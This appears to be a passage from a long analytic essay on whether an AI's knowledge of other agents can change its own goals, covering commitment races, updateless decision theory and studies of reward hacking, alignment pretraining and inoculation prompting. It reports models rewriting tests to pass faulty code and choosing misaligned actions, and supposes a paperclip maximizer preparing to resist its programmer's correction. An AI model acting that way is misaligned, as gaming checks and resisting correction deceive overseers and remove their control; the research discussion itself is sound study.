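### Racing to commit

In the game of Chicken, the rival wins by locking its wheel before Clippy can lock its own. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thinks advanced AI systems might be drawn into similar contests. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), he considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to a credible threat, even one made purely to exploit them. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control the rest.

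An agent can commit first without acting earlier in time, because the order depends on what each agent knows when it chooses. An agent gives way to the commitments it has already learned about, so it can lose the advantage of committing first by studying its rival too soon. If it commits before it learns the rival's plans, the rival may have to adapt to it instead. Clippy therefore has a reason to put off learning about its neighbours, even when the research would use none of its resources.

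The danger is that both will commit. Suppose that Clippy and its rival each choose whether to lock their wheel, and learn the other's choice only after making their own. If only one locks its wheel, the other swerves, so the one that locked gets 4 and the other gets 1. If neither does, they toss coins as before and expect 2 each. If both do, they crash and get 0. When the rival locks its wheel with probability *c*, Clippy expects 4(1 − *c*) from locking its own and *c* + 2(1 − *c*) from leaving it free, so locking is better whenever *c* is below 2/3.

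In the symmetric equilibrium, each therefore locks its wheel with probability 2/3. They crash in 4/9 of meetings, and each expects 4/3 tonnes, compared with 2 tonnes if neither could lock its wheel.

Kokotajlo gives an example in which the agents mean well. Two machines each resolve to punish bullies, but they have different ideas of a fair bargain. Suppose they can make 5 tonnes of paperclips and 10 tonnes of staples, and that each further tonne of paperclips, up to a total of 10, means giving up 2 tonnes of staples. One machine favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains and gives 5 tonnes of paperclips and 10 of staples. The other favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same share of the most it could get, or 6⅔ tonnes of each. If the staple-maker has bound itself to the first solution and the paperclip-maker to the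 second, each will regard the other's demand as bullying, and they will fight.

One objection is that a clever machine would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that the machine has a reason to think longer but also a reason to commit before others do, so it may commit before it is wise enough to do so well. Another objection is that people seldom ruin each other this way. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a machine may only need to edit its code, and that concern for reputation may restrain machines less. He isn't certain that the problem is large. The problem also arises only if an agent can make a commitment that others can see and believe.

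### Choosing a policy before learning

Some decision theorists think an agent can avoid the harm without staying ignorant. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong. In this theory, a policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything, whereas an ordinary agent picks the best action given what it has observed.

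Suppose Clippy has its camera and a policy of copying the rival, swerving if the rival swerves and going straight if the rival goes straight. If the rival knows this, it swerves, because swerving gets it 3 and locking its wheel gets it 0, and both get 3. Clippy expected only 2 tonnes when it couldn't see, so the camera now helps it even though the rival knows about it.

The policy works only if Clippy would crash when it saw the rival going straight. It could still save a tonne by swerving at that point, so an ordinary agent would swerve, and a rival that foresaw this would lock its wheel.

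The first limit is that some rivals will go straight regardless, because they can't read Clippy's policy or can't change their own course. If a proportion *q* of rivals are like this, copying gets 3(1 − *q*) on average. A Clippy that always gives way gets 1, because every rival that knows this will go straight. Copying is better when *q* is below 2/3, but Clippy has to estimate *q* before it learns which kind of rival it has met, and a bad estimate will cause many crashes.

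A second difficulty is that copying isn't Clippy's best policy. Always going straight yields 4 if the rival is the kind that gives way. But the rival can reason the same way, and if both agents adopt this policy, they get nothing. Kokotajlo therefore thinks updateless reasoning may make the race worse. Becoming updateless means making a great many commitments at once, and an agent has a strong incentive to do it before others do.

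The theory also doesn't specify how early "before learning" should be. A machine that fixes its policy when it is first switched on will rely on crude beliefs about other agents, and it will keep to the policy even after learning that those beliefs were wrong. If it waits until it has thought more, it may learn of a rival's commitment in the meantime. No real agent can work out all the consequences of a policy before choosing it. Kokotajlo recalls that he resolved to be updateless when he first learned about the idea, and was later glad that he couldn't bind himself.

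Agents could also agree that commitments take effect only after a fixed delay, during which everyone can see the others' proposed commitments and withdraw their own. This would prevent some accidental crashes. But the agents would have to adopt the rule before any of them had committed, and they might then compete over who withdraws last.

### Whether being worth studying is a protection

Knowledge of other agents may help the one who has it, and some people hope it will also protect the agents worth knowing about. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, argued in a television interview in April 2023 that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. He has repeated the argument since.

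The negotiation experiments give some support to the idea that people benefit from being understood, since candidates earned more when recruiters tried to understand them. But a recruiter needed the candidate's agreement to get any deal at all. Being understood is much less of a benefit to someone whose consent the other side doesn't need.

Clippy's interest in people would be purely instrumental, so it would end once Clippy had the information or could get it more easily elsewhere. Suppose the first year of observing humanity teaches Clippy enough to make 1,000 extra tonnes of paperclips, and each further year teaches it half as much as the one before. Suppose also that it could make 100 tonnes a year from the land and materials that people use. The fourth year of observation would still be worth 125 tonnes, but the fifth would be worth only 62.5, so Clippy would stop after four. It might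 stop sooner if it could learn nearly as much from a few thousand people, or from detailed records and simulations.

Bostrom similarly warns against relying on instrumental reasons for safety. People might arrange things so that a machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi can calculate the most by promoting human welfare. If it later found that it could calculate more by destroying humanity, it would turn against people at once.

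Musk could answer that his machine would want to understand things for their own sake, so it wouldn't stop there. But people would still matter to it only as a source of understanding, and it would have a reason to replace them with anything that taught it more. Humanity is more interesting than bare rock, but it would be safe only if it were also more interesting than anything else the machine could make from the same resources, such as millions of simulated civilizations with different histories. This is Sharadin's point that whether an act promotes something depends on what one compares the act with.

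A better defence of Musk's view is that people keep changing, so nobody could ever finish studying them. A machine can't know which questions it will have in a thousand years, and it can't bring back a species it didn't record well enough. If it has the resources of many other planets, it might lose very little by leaving people on this one. These are good reasons for a curious machine to delay getting rid of people, perhaps for a long time. They are weaker reasons for it to treat people well, since a scientist who finds mice interesting may keep thousands of them in cages and learn most from the ones she makes ill.

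## Whether modelling another's values changes the modeller

Clippy can study a rival's love of staples without coming to share it, because its program stores what the rival wants separately from its own utility function. People and language models lack this clear separation. A person draws on her own memories and feelings to understand a friend, and a language model uses the same network to predict what a villain would say and to write its own answers. Either might adopt some of the values it models, and several experiments give evidence about how much.

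### Imagining how a friend would feel

Simulation theory holds that people predict others by imagining themselves in the others' place. If so, their own desires may distort the prediction. In *Simulating Other People Changes the Self* (2019), Meyer, Zhao and Tamir tested whether imagining how others feel can, in turn, distort people's memories of their own feelings. In their first study, 185 people recalled 42 experiences of their own, such as receiving good news, and marked on a sliding scale how good or bad each had felt. They then imagined how a friend they considered similar to themselves would feel in 14 of these situations, and how the average American would feel in another 14. Finally, they rated all their own memories again.

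Meyer and colleagues measured the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of the other person, and checked whether it had shrunk by the second round. They did the same for personality traits, such as "charming" and "unreliable", and for physical traits, such as "clean" and "symmetrical".

| What people rated | Whom or what they considered | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories (185 people) | A similar friend | 11.34 | 9.34 |
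| | The average American | 22.89 | 21.97 |
| Personality (180 people) | A similar friend | 15.78 | 13.85 |
| | Walter Cronkite, a newsreader | 19.33 | 18.21 |
| Physical traits (201 people) | A similar friend | 21.73 | 19.52 |
| | The Empire State Building | 34.92 | 33.98 |
| Memories (401 people) | Someone different whom they liked | 14.01 | 12.30 |
| | Someone different whom they disliked | 20.10 | 19.16 |

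The gap shrank by about 2 points for friends and people they liked, and by about 1 point for the rest, including the building. These shifts were small but consistent. In the first study, the difference between the two rounds accounted for 21 per cent of the variation not explained by other effects.

Thinking about a skyscraper probably doesn't make people more like one, and Meyer and colleagues suggest instead that the task had made people's knowledge of themselves unusually easy to recall. Alternatively, people may have come to use the slider differently as the session went on, which would bring their second ratings of themselves closer to the ratings they had just given others, whoever the others were. This could explain the 1 point that appears throughout, but not the extra point for friends. In the first study, people also changed their ratings of a memory more after imagining a friend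 in that situation (by 4.0 points on average, up or down) than after imagining the average American (2.9) or nobody (3.0).

Another study compared imagining someone's feelings with being told about them. After reading a description of a stranger, 168 people imagined how the stranger would feel in half of the situations, and for the other half read answers that the experimenters claimed were the stranger's own. The gap shrank from 10.46 to 8.91 points when people had imagined the answers, but grew from 10.46 to 11.53 when they had only read them.

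Meyer and colleagues conclude that people move towards someone only when they work out that person's feelings for themselves. When people instead read a stranger's answers, the gap between their ratings and those answers grew. This may mean little, because the experimenters had made up the answers by moving each person's first ratings up or down at random by a certain amount. Suppose a woman first rates a memory at 60, the invented answer is equally likely to be 55 or 65, and her second rating is 68 by chance. The gap was 5 points and is now either 13 or 3, an average of 8. Random variation can therefore widen the gap even if the answers have no influence on her. The safest conclusion is that reading a stranger's answers did not draw people towards the stranger. Clippy also studies its rivals this way, by collecting data about them.

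The shift lasted at least a day in one study, where the gap fell from 13.71 to 12.99 points among the 136 of 310 participants who returned. Meyer and colleagues report the same result for a repeat with 256 people, but their published averages show the gap growing from 11.63 to 12.27, so the repeat is hard to rely on. Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir (2022) found in *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* that changes to memories last at least 48 hours. They also found that thinking about one trait in another person can change how people rate themselves on related traits. But two of the three researchers had worked on the original studies, so this is not an independent replication.

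None of these studies measured values. A woman may remember a rejection as slightly less painful after imagining it happening to a thick-skinned friend, yet still care about the same things as before. Meyer and colleagues mention two earlier findings that are more relevant to values. People's intention to help strengthens more when they imagine a similar person helping than when they imagine a dissimilar one. People also adjust their attitudes to match those of someone they want to get on with. But the people in the first case may already have valued helping, and those in the second had a motive to agree that was unrelated to understanding the other person.

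These experiments show that imagining someone else can slightly change how people describe themselves, but they do not show that it changes people's terminal goals. The effect is weakest when the other person seems different or unlikeable, so an anthropologist is probably at less risk from alien values than from the values of people she resembles and likes.

### Training a model on descriptions of itself

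A language model is a network that developers train to predict text by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights. This stage, pretraining, uses a vast amount of writing by and about people with all kinds of values. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by having it imitate good answers or by rewarding it for giving them.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, published in early 2025 by Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether a model starts to behave in a way it has only read about. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the person who set it intended, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. The researchers generated two sets of documents, one describing Claude, Anthropic's model, as always hacking when it gets the chance, and the other describing it as never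 doing so. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it.

Hu and colleagues trained several pretrained models on one set of documents or the other, then gave them tasks that invited mild cheating, or hacking. In one task, the model had to write a persuasive review of a phone, and exaggeration counted as hacking. The largest model hacked in 4.7 per cent of cases before the extra training, 9.1 per cent after the first set and 3.5 per cent after the second. For another model, Haiku, the figures were 4.1, 7.2 and 2.9 per cent. There were exceptions, such as a large model that did not hack more after training on documents saying that Claude always hacks.

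The models also wrote out their reasoning on what the researchers told them was a private scratchpad. The largest model reasoned about how to maximize its reward in 0.5 per cent of responses at first. This rose to 7.3 per cent after the first set of documents and to 2.2 per cent after the second, even though the second set improved the model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues think the second increase happened because some of those documents explained that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward.

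Later training removed most of the damage. The Haiku model trained on the first set, then briefly taught how to format its answers, tried to overwrite the test code in 0.09 per cent of programming tasks, compared with 0.02 per cent for a model trained on neither set. After realistic post-training, such attempts fell to about zero, and deception returned to normal in all but one version, where it rose from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent. Small increases in milder hacking and political flattery sometimes remained.

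In a side experiment, post-training made reasoning about reward rare in every model. When the researchers then rewarded the models for hacking, those that had earlier read documents saying that Claude always hacks came to reason about reward far more often than the others. So the documents could still affect how a model responded to new training after their effect on its behaviour had largely disappeared.

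Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they used far more text on the subject than a model would normally be trained on, all of it at the end of pretraining. Both sets of documents were about Claude, which is the important point for Clippy. A model that will play the part of Claude learns from them how to play it. This is more like telling a child that she is a liar than giving her a book about liars. The experiment therefore can't show whether reading about some other agent's reward hacking would have had the same effect.

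### Stories about other machines

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used documents about AI systems in general. It compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, which differed only in the text about AI in their pretraining data. Two of them were trained on millions of extra documents, about 1 per cent of their training text, in which AIs faced serious temptations. In one model's documents the AIs gave in, and in the other's they resisted.

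The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. They had based the extra documents on one group of scenarios, drawn from articles, and held back a second group, drawn from textbooks, to see whether the effects would carry over.

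| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 percentage points on the questions they were based on, and not at all on the rest. After all the models had the same post-training, the one trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained only on ordinary web text. The documents about aligned AIs had a much larger effect, and much of it lasted. After post-training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made misaligned choices in 9 per cent of cases,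 compared with 34 per cent for the model trained only on web text.

The models do seem to have learned something bad from the ordinary web text, since removing most of its discussion of AI considerably lowered their misalignment scores. But the model with the lowest scores had read all of that discussion. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about aligned AIs gave similar results whether or not the web text was also filtered. In these tests, then, a model could know a lot about misaligned goals without choosing according to them, if it had also read enough about AIs that reject such goals. Many of the added documents described an AI considering the misaligned action before deciding against it.

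When the documents about misaligned AIs came only near the end of pretraining, they raised the rate of misaligned choices by more, and some of the increase remained after post-training. According to a forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, harmless further training can undo part of post-training, so that a model moves back towards its earlier rate of misaligned choices.

It is hard to tell from these scores what goals a model has. Tice and colleagues designed the questions to measure how a model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave. A model that has read many stories about treacherous assistants may choose the treacherous option because it predicts that an assistant would, as a viewer might guess the end of a familiar kind of film. When people use the model as an assistant, its prediction also determines what it does, so the difference between predicting and wanting may not matter much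 to them. The difference does matter to the argument about Clippy, because a change in the character a model plays is weak evidence of a change in anything it wants for its own sake. The models were also small, chose between two written answers, and went through no reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition.

Later evidence is mixed. According to the literature review in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), one team found that training on documents about an AI's principles improved its behaviour in new situations, and that the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. Another found that the effects of such training tended to disappear when developers then trained the model to reason, and that the training brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests.

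*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes the more thorough approach of adding first-person reflections, based on a written set of principles, to about 10 per cent of the documents a model reads in pretraining. The model therefore learns what other people value alongside commentary from the point of view it is meant to have. An anthropologist does something similar when she writes her own opinions in the margins of her field notes.

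### Knowing toxicity well enough to remove it

Tice and colleagues compare their puzzling result, in which a model trained on more text about misaligned AIs ended up better behaved, with an earlier finding about offensive language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights on clean web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They wanted to know whether learning more about toxic language would make a model easier to stop from using it.

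Their reasoning starts from how a network represents concepts. Roughly speaking, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. Write *v*ᵢ for the direction of concept *i*, as a vector of length 1. The overlap between two concepts is |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, which is 0 when their directions are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

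*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|.

Some entanglement is unavoidable when a network has more concepts than dimensions. With *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the most entangled one has an entanglement of at least

√[(*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)].

For 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Li and colleagues trained toy networks of this size and found that concepts that were rare in the training text were unusually entangled. Adding examples of a rare concept made it less entangled.

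A concept is hard to remove from a model when it is entangled with others. Engineers can steer a model by shifting its internal activity away from a concept while it writes. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with bluntness, a shift of 10 units away from toxicity also moves the model 8 units away from bluntness. A model that has seen little toxic text may have no separate direction for toxicity, in which case steering it away from toxicity would damage other things.

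The experiments with the larger models fit this account. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the text these models wrote to continue a set of test prompts.

| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.40 | 36.30 | 19.82 |
| Clean text plus 10% from 4chan | 49.50 | 16.25 | 2.63 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. Even weak steering made it much less toxic, and hardly any worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering harmed its predictions more than it harmed the clean model's. Li and colleagues found that steering worked best when about 10 per cent of the training text came from 4chan, and that the benefit shrank above that share.

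The advantage also appeared with other treatments, though less reliably. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model had a toxicity of 38.86, while the model with 10 per cent of its data from 4chan had 27.45. After training on good answers alone, the two were close, at 39.27 and 37.62.

Training on toxic text therefore had two effects. Some of the toxicity carried over into the model's output, as we would expect from Bugmaster's argument. But the model also came to represent toxicity more distinctly, which allowed engineers to suppress it. A person may likewise have to know envy well to recognise it in himself. The analogy is imperfect because the engineers steered the model from outside, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model would have used its better knowledge to restrain itself. Li and colleagues also studied only one trait, in models far smaller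 than those in everyday use.

### Explaining bad behaviour away

A model can even practise a behaviour without adopting it in general, if its training includes a suitable explanation for the behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English, often still in capitals.

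Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the examples less surprising. Training reduces the model's loss, which is −ln *p* for an answer to which the model gave probability *p*. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01. The loss is about 4.6, and training will change the model a great deal to reduce it. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1, and training will change the model little. The model could already speak Spanish when asked, so training need not turn it into a model that always speaks Spanish.

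Two further tests support this explanation. In one, an instruction that described the unwanted behaviour protected the model, but a similar instruction that left the behaviour out had no effect. In the other, the researchers taught a model that a character called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

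Inoculation matters more when training a model in a narrow habit also changes its wider behaviour. Researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure code may also express hostility to humans, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues produced some of this effect by training a model to prefer unpopular art and music, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. When they put the words "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples, most of the wider misalignment disappeared, but the model still learned the narrow habit.

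A similar method works in reinforcement learning. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports that adding a single line to models' instructions presenting reward hacking as acceptable cut their wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although they hacked their rewards over 99 per cent of the time with or without it. The proposed explanation is that models learn in pretraining that agents who cheat tend to be bad in other ways, so learning to cheat makes them more like those agents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes related work at Anthropic in which documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour eliminated the wider misalignment.

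On this account, what a model has learned about other agents can affect which of their values it takes on. If it had never learned that people who cheat are usually malicious, cheating might not have made it malicious. But such knowledge also lets a short instruction limit the damage, because the model has also learned that someone may do a bad thing on request without being bad.

### Where the barriers leak

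An inoculated model retains the ability to behave badly. Tan and colleagues found that instructions such as "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models, even though these instructions did not appear in training and called only for bad code. The researchers had no explanation for this.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which training had led models to identify themselves as Hitler. The researchers inoculated some of them by adding an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known person of the twentieth century might have done. None of the inoculated models called itself Hitler without the instruction, but 90 per cent did with it, and slight rewordings had a similar effect. Without any instruction, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers in 2 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for models that had not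 been inoculated. With some of the test instructions, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13 per cent. In another version of the experiment, even an instruction to take on a helpful, honest and harmless character made misaligned answers much more common.

Edward James Young describes an attempt to build a stronger barrier by training a model with 120 billion weights on documents in which AIs are misaligned only in a quarantine mode, marked by an invented word. According to *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every new instruction that contained the word made the model more misaligned. Instructions that negated the original wording, or replaced the invented word with ordinary English synonyms, often did so too, though the size of the effect varied widely between training runs. The model had learned to respond more to the word than to its meaning in context, so telling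 the model it was not in quarantine could have the same effect as telling it that it was.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps to explain why these leaks vary in size. Instructions bring back more of the unwanted behaviour when they put the network into an internal state closer to the one that the inoculating instruction produced. Similarity between these internal states predicted the size of the leak better than similarity in wording did. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) examines one possible remedy, which is to train the inoculated model again to give its normal answers even when the inoculating instruction is present.

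### Separate goals and shared weights

Clippy, chess programs and systems that use inverse reinforcement learning store other agents' goals separately from their own. A language model in training has no such separation, because its predictions about a treacherous AI and its own decisions depend on the same weights. Training that improves the predictions changes those weights, and may change the decisions too. This happened in the experiments with Claude documents and with 4chan. The effect was small or temporary in some cases, but nothing in the network's design guaranteed that.

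When a trained model reads a document during a conversation, by contrast, its weights stay the same, so any effect on its behaviour normally ends with the conversation. It can therefore read about Pebblesorters without any lasting effect, unless its developers later train it on what it read. The document may still influence it during the conversation, as the experiments with instructions show.

People are closer to a network in training, because they can't read a book or imagine a friend's feelings without forming memories. But the changes that Meyer and colleagues measured were slight, and people in their studies became more like a stranger only when they imagined the stranger's feelings, not when they read the answers. Asking others how they feel, rather than imagining it, may therefore be a better way to understand them without becoming more like them.

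The models in these experiments also did not choose their training text. Clippy would choose what it reads, and if it ran on a single network, it would have reason to avoid texts that describe Clippy as a lover of staples. It might read such texts only while its weights are fixed, or add its own comments before training on them. To choose well, it would have to predict how training on each text would change it. Tice and colleagues could inspect all of their training text and compare whole models, but still had no clear explanation for several of the changes they found.

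## Whether what an agent learns can unsettle its terminal goals

Training can change what a language model does without giving it any reason to change. By contrast, Bugmaster predicted that if Clippy studied itself, it would find that nothing justifies its goal and would drop the goal for that reason. An agent might also change its goals after learning a moral truth that moves anyone who grasps it, or after learning that the things it wants don't exist in the form it supposed.

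### Discovering that a goal is arbitrary

Suppose Clippy reads its own records and finds that it wants paperclips only because a programmer needed an example and had a paperclip on her desk. Bugmaster's argument then has two steps:

1. Clippy learns that its goal has no deeper justification.
2. Clippy therefore stops pursuing the goal.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. The missing premise is that Clippy wants to pursue only goals that have a justification, and wants this more than it wants paperclips.

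Clippy has no such desire. Its utility function counts paperclips, and the history of that function makes no difference to how many paperclips a plan will produce. Digging for ore still has an expected yield of 3 tonnes, and melting scrap 4, whether the programmer chose paperclips after years of thought or by rolling a die. The discovery could still be useful to Clippy. If the goal was a mistake, the programmer may try to correct it, and Clippy can prepare for that so it can go on making paperclips.

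Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Bugmaster's argument works only if Clippy is ends-rational, as many people are, at least in part. A man who has always despised the people of the next village because he believes they are dishonest may stop when he learns that the feeling began with his grandfather's quarrel over a fence, since he no longer has grounds for that belief. But if he learns that he loves his children because natural selection favoured loving parents, he will most likely go on loving them, because his love doesn't depend on any belief about where it comes from.

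Bugmaster's Bible reader is like the man with his contempt, because religious faith includes beliefs that evidence can count against. Clippy's desire for paperclips is more like the love of the children.

The demand for justification also has to stop somewhere. In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one participant gave the example of Gandhi's opposition to murder. Gandhi may oppose murder because of something else he cares about, and care about that because of a third thing, but the series ends in something like the golden rule, for which he has no further reason. An agent that had to drop every goal without a further reason would drop the last goal in the series and then everything that depended on it. An agent that wanted paperclips would also have no reason to switch to staples, because a desire for staples would be just as arbitrary.

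An engineer could build a machine that makes paperclips only as long as it believes there is a good reason to. The machine's terminal goal would be to do whatever there is good reason to do. If it learned that there was no good reason to make paperclips, it would stop making them, but its terminal goal would stay the same.

Bugmaster might reply that the loss needn't result from reasoning. Someone who reads a great deal about the evolution of love may feel less of it for a while, without concluding that she should. This could happen to a mind that keeps its beliefs and motives in the same network, but not to Clippy, whose utility function is separate from its beliefs.

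### Moral truths that motivate

According to motivational internalism, anyone who grasps a moral truth is motivated by it. Someone who understands that theft is wrong, for example, has at least some motive not to steal. If this is right, if there are moral truths, and if a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, Clippy would come to care about something besides paperclips, even without a prior desire for justified goals.

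David Hume held that a belief, even one about what is good, cannot lead anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom points out that this theory would support the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs could motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override the moral motive. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire.

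Bugmaster is partly right even if other desires can override a moral motive. Suppose that once Clippy grasps that theft is wrong, its motive not to steal is as strong as its desire for 5 tonnes of paperclips. It will still steal steel if it can make 8 tonnes of paperclips from it, but no longer if it can make only 3. Clippy's terminal goals have changed because of something it learned, though it remains mostly a paperclip maximizer, so the orthogonality thesis needs little revision.

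Whether Clippy might never acquire the beliefs depends on what intelligence is. Bostrom defines it as skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve ends. He thinks an agent could have this skill perfectly and still lack whatever faculty it needs to understand moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at arranging his life around it.

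One forum commenter said that a machine unable to discover moral truths should count as crazy rather than rational. That may be right, but Bostrom's thesis is about what such a machine could do, and the machine would go on making paperclips either way.

These replies show only that an intelligent agent could keep its terminal goals despite what it learns. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that it would be hard to prevent such agents from existing. If an agent wants its successor to share its goal but suspects that great intelligence leads to morality, it will try to make the successor an exception. For all superintelligent machines to share the same morality, nearly every such attempt would have to fail, including attempts by designers who knew about the danger.

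Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a certain action. People could connect it to a much simpler machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The simpler machine would ask the oracle what each plan would lead to and carry out the one that made the most paperclips, so the pair would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. The machine choosing the plans would never have to grasp a moral truth. An internalist could answer that an oracle this capable would itself grasp the moral truths and refuse to help. But then, he observes, only machines with certain goals could have the general skill of predicting consequences, which is hard to believe.

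A simpler precaution would be to avoid moral inquiry. Clippy might do this because it expects that thinking about morality would make it stop wanting paperclips, and that fewer paperclips would then exist. But it would have to know that moral thinking would change its goals without having done that thinking. If it knew exactly which truth would convert it and why that truth was compelling, it would already have grasped the truth and, according to internalism, would already be motivated by it. If it knew nothing about the truth, it couldn't tell that studying ethics was more likely to change its goals than studying geometry.

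Clippy may need only a rough idea of where the danger lies, just as people can avoid a minefield without knowing where each mine is. It may have noticed that some humans give up old aims after moral reflection. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips in its lifetime. Studying ethics would help it predict people and so make 10 tonnes more, but if the study converted it, it would make none. The study is worthwhile only if the chance of conversion is below 10/1,010, or just under 1 per cent. Clippy could reduce the risk by letting a sealed-off copy do the study and shutting the copy down if its values began to shift. Clippy would have to see the copy's choices to notice the shift, but it wouldn't have to read the argument that caused it.

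Clippy has little evidence for estimating that chance. Many clever people have studied ethics and still disagree, so a machine no cleverer than them could probably study it without being converted. But the danger might begin just above that level, and a machine still improving itself could reach it before it thought to take precautions.

### When the world lacks what the goal refers to

"Perform physics experiments" passed the critic's test in the 2013 thread because Clippy can do physics to maximize expected paperclips. But physics can also leave an agent unsure what its goal means.

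De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, explains how learning can unsettle an agent's terminal goals. An agent predicts the results of its actions with a model of the world, which he calls its ontology. Its utility function assigns numbers to the states or objects in that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the function may no longer apply to anything, and the agent can't plan until it has resolved this "ontological crisis". His example is a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, it has to work out what it should now keep constant.

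His proposal is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and value it accordingly. Let φ(*o* | *n*) be the probability with which new state *n* counts as old state *o*, and let *U(o)* be the utility of the old state. The new state is then worth

Σₒ φ(*o* | *n*) *U(o)*.

The agent needs a second map, from old states to new ones, and it chooses the two maps together so that each model matches the other as closely as possible. To check the match, it translates a state in the new model into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The agent does the same in the opposite direction, and also compares the two models' predictions of what it will see. It measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution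 approximates another, and looks for the maps that make the total smallest.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best translation his program found and the resulting values for two goals: the original one and a different one, which is to stand in old cell 3.

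| New cell | Counts as | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Old cell 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | Old cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Old cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

Most people would expect an agent that wanted to be at the right end of the corridor to want the right end of the longer corridor too. De Blanc allows, with some reluctance, that it might instead stand one step short of the end. Old cell 4 was both the right end and the cell three steps from the left end, and in the longer corridor these are different cells. The old utility function gave a number to the cell, not to either description of it, so it doesn't determine which description matters.

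The procedure doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. The program started from random maps and improved them in small steps, and it ended at several different pairs of maps that no small change could improve. The translation in the table was the best of ten runs. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and a different translation might come out best under a different measure of mismatch.

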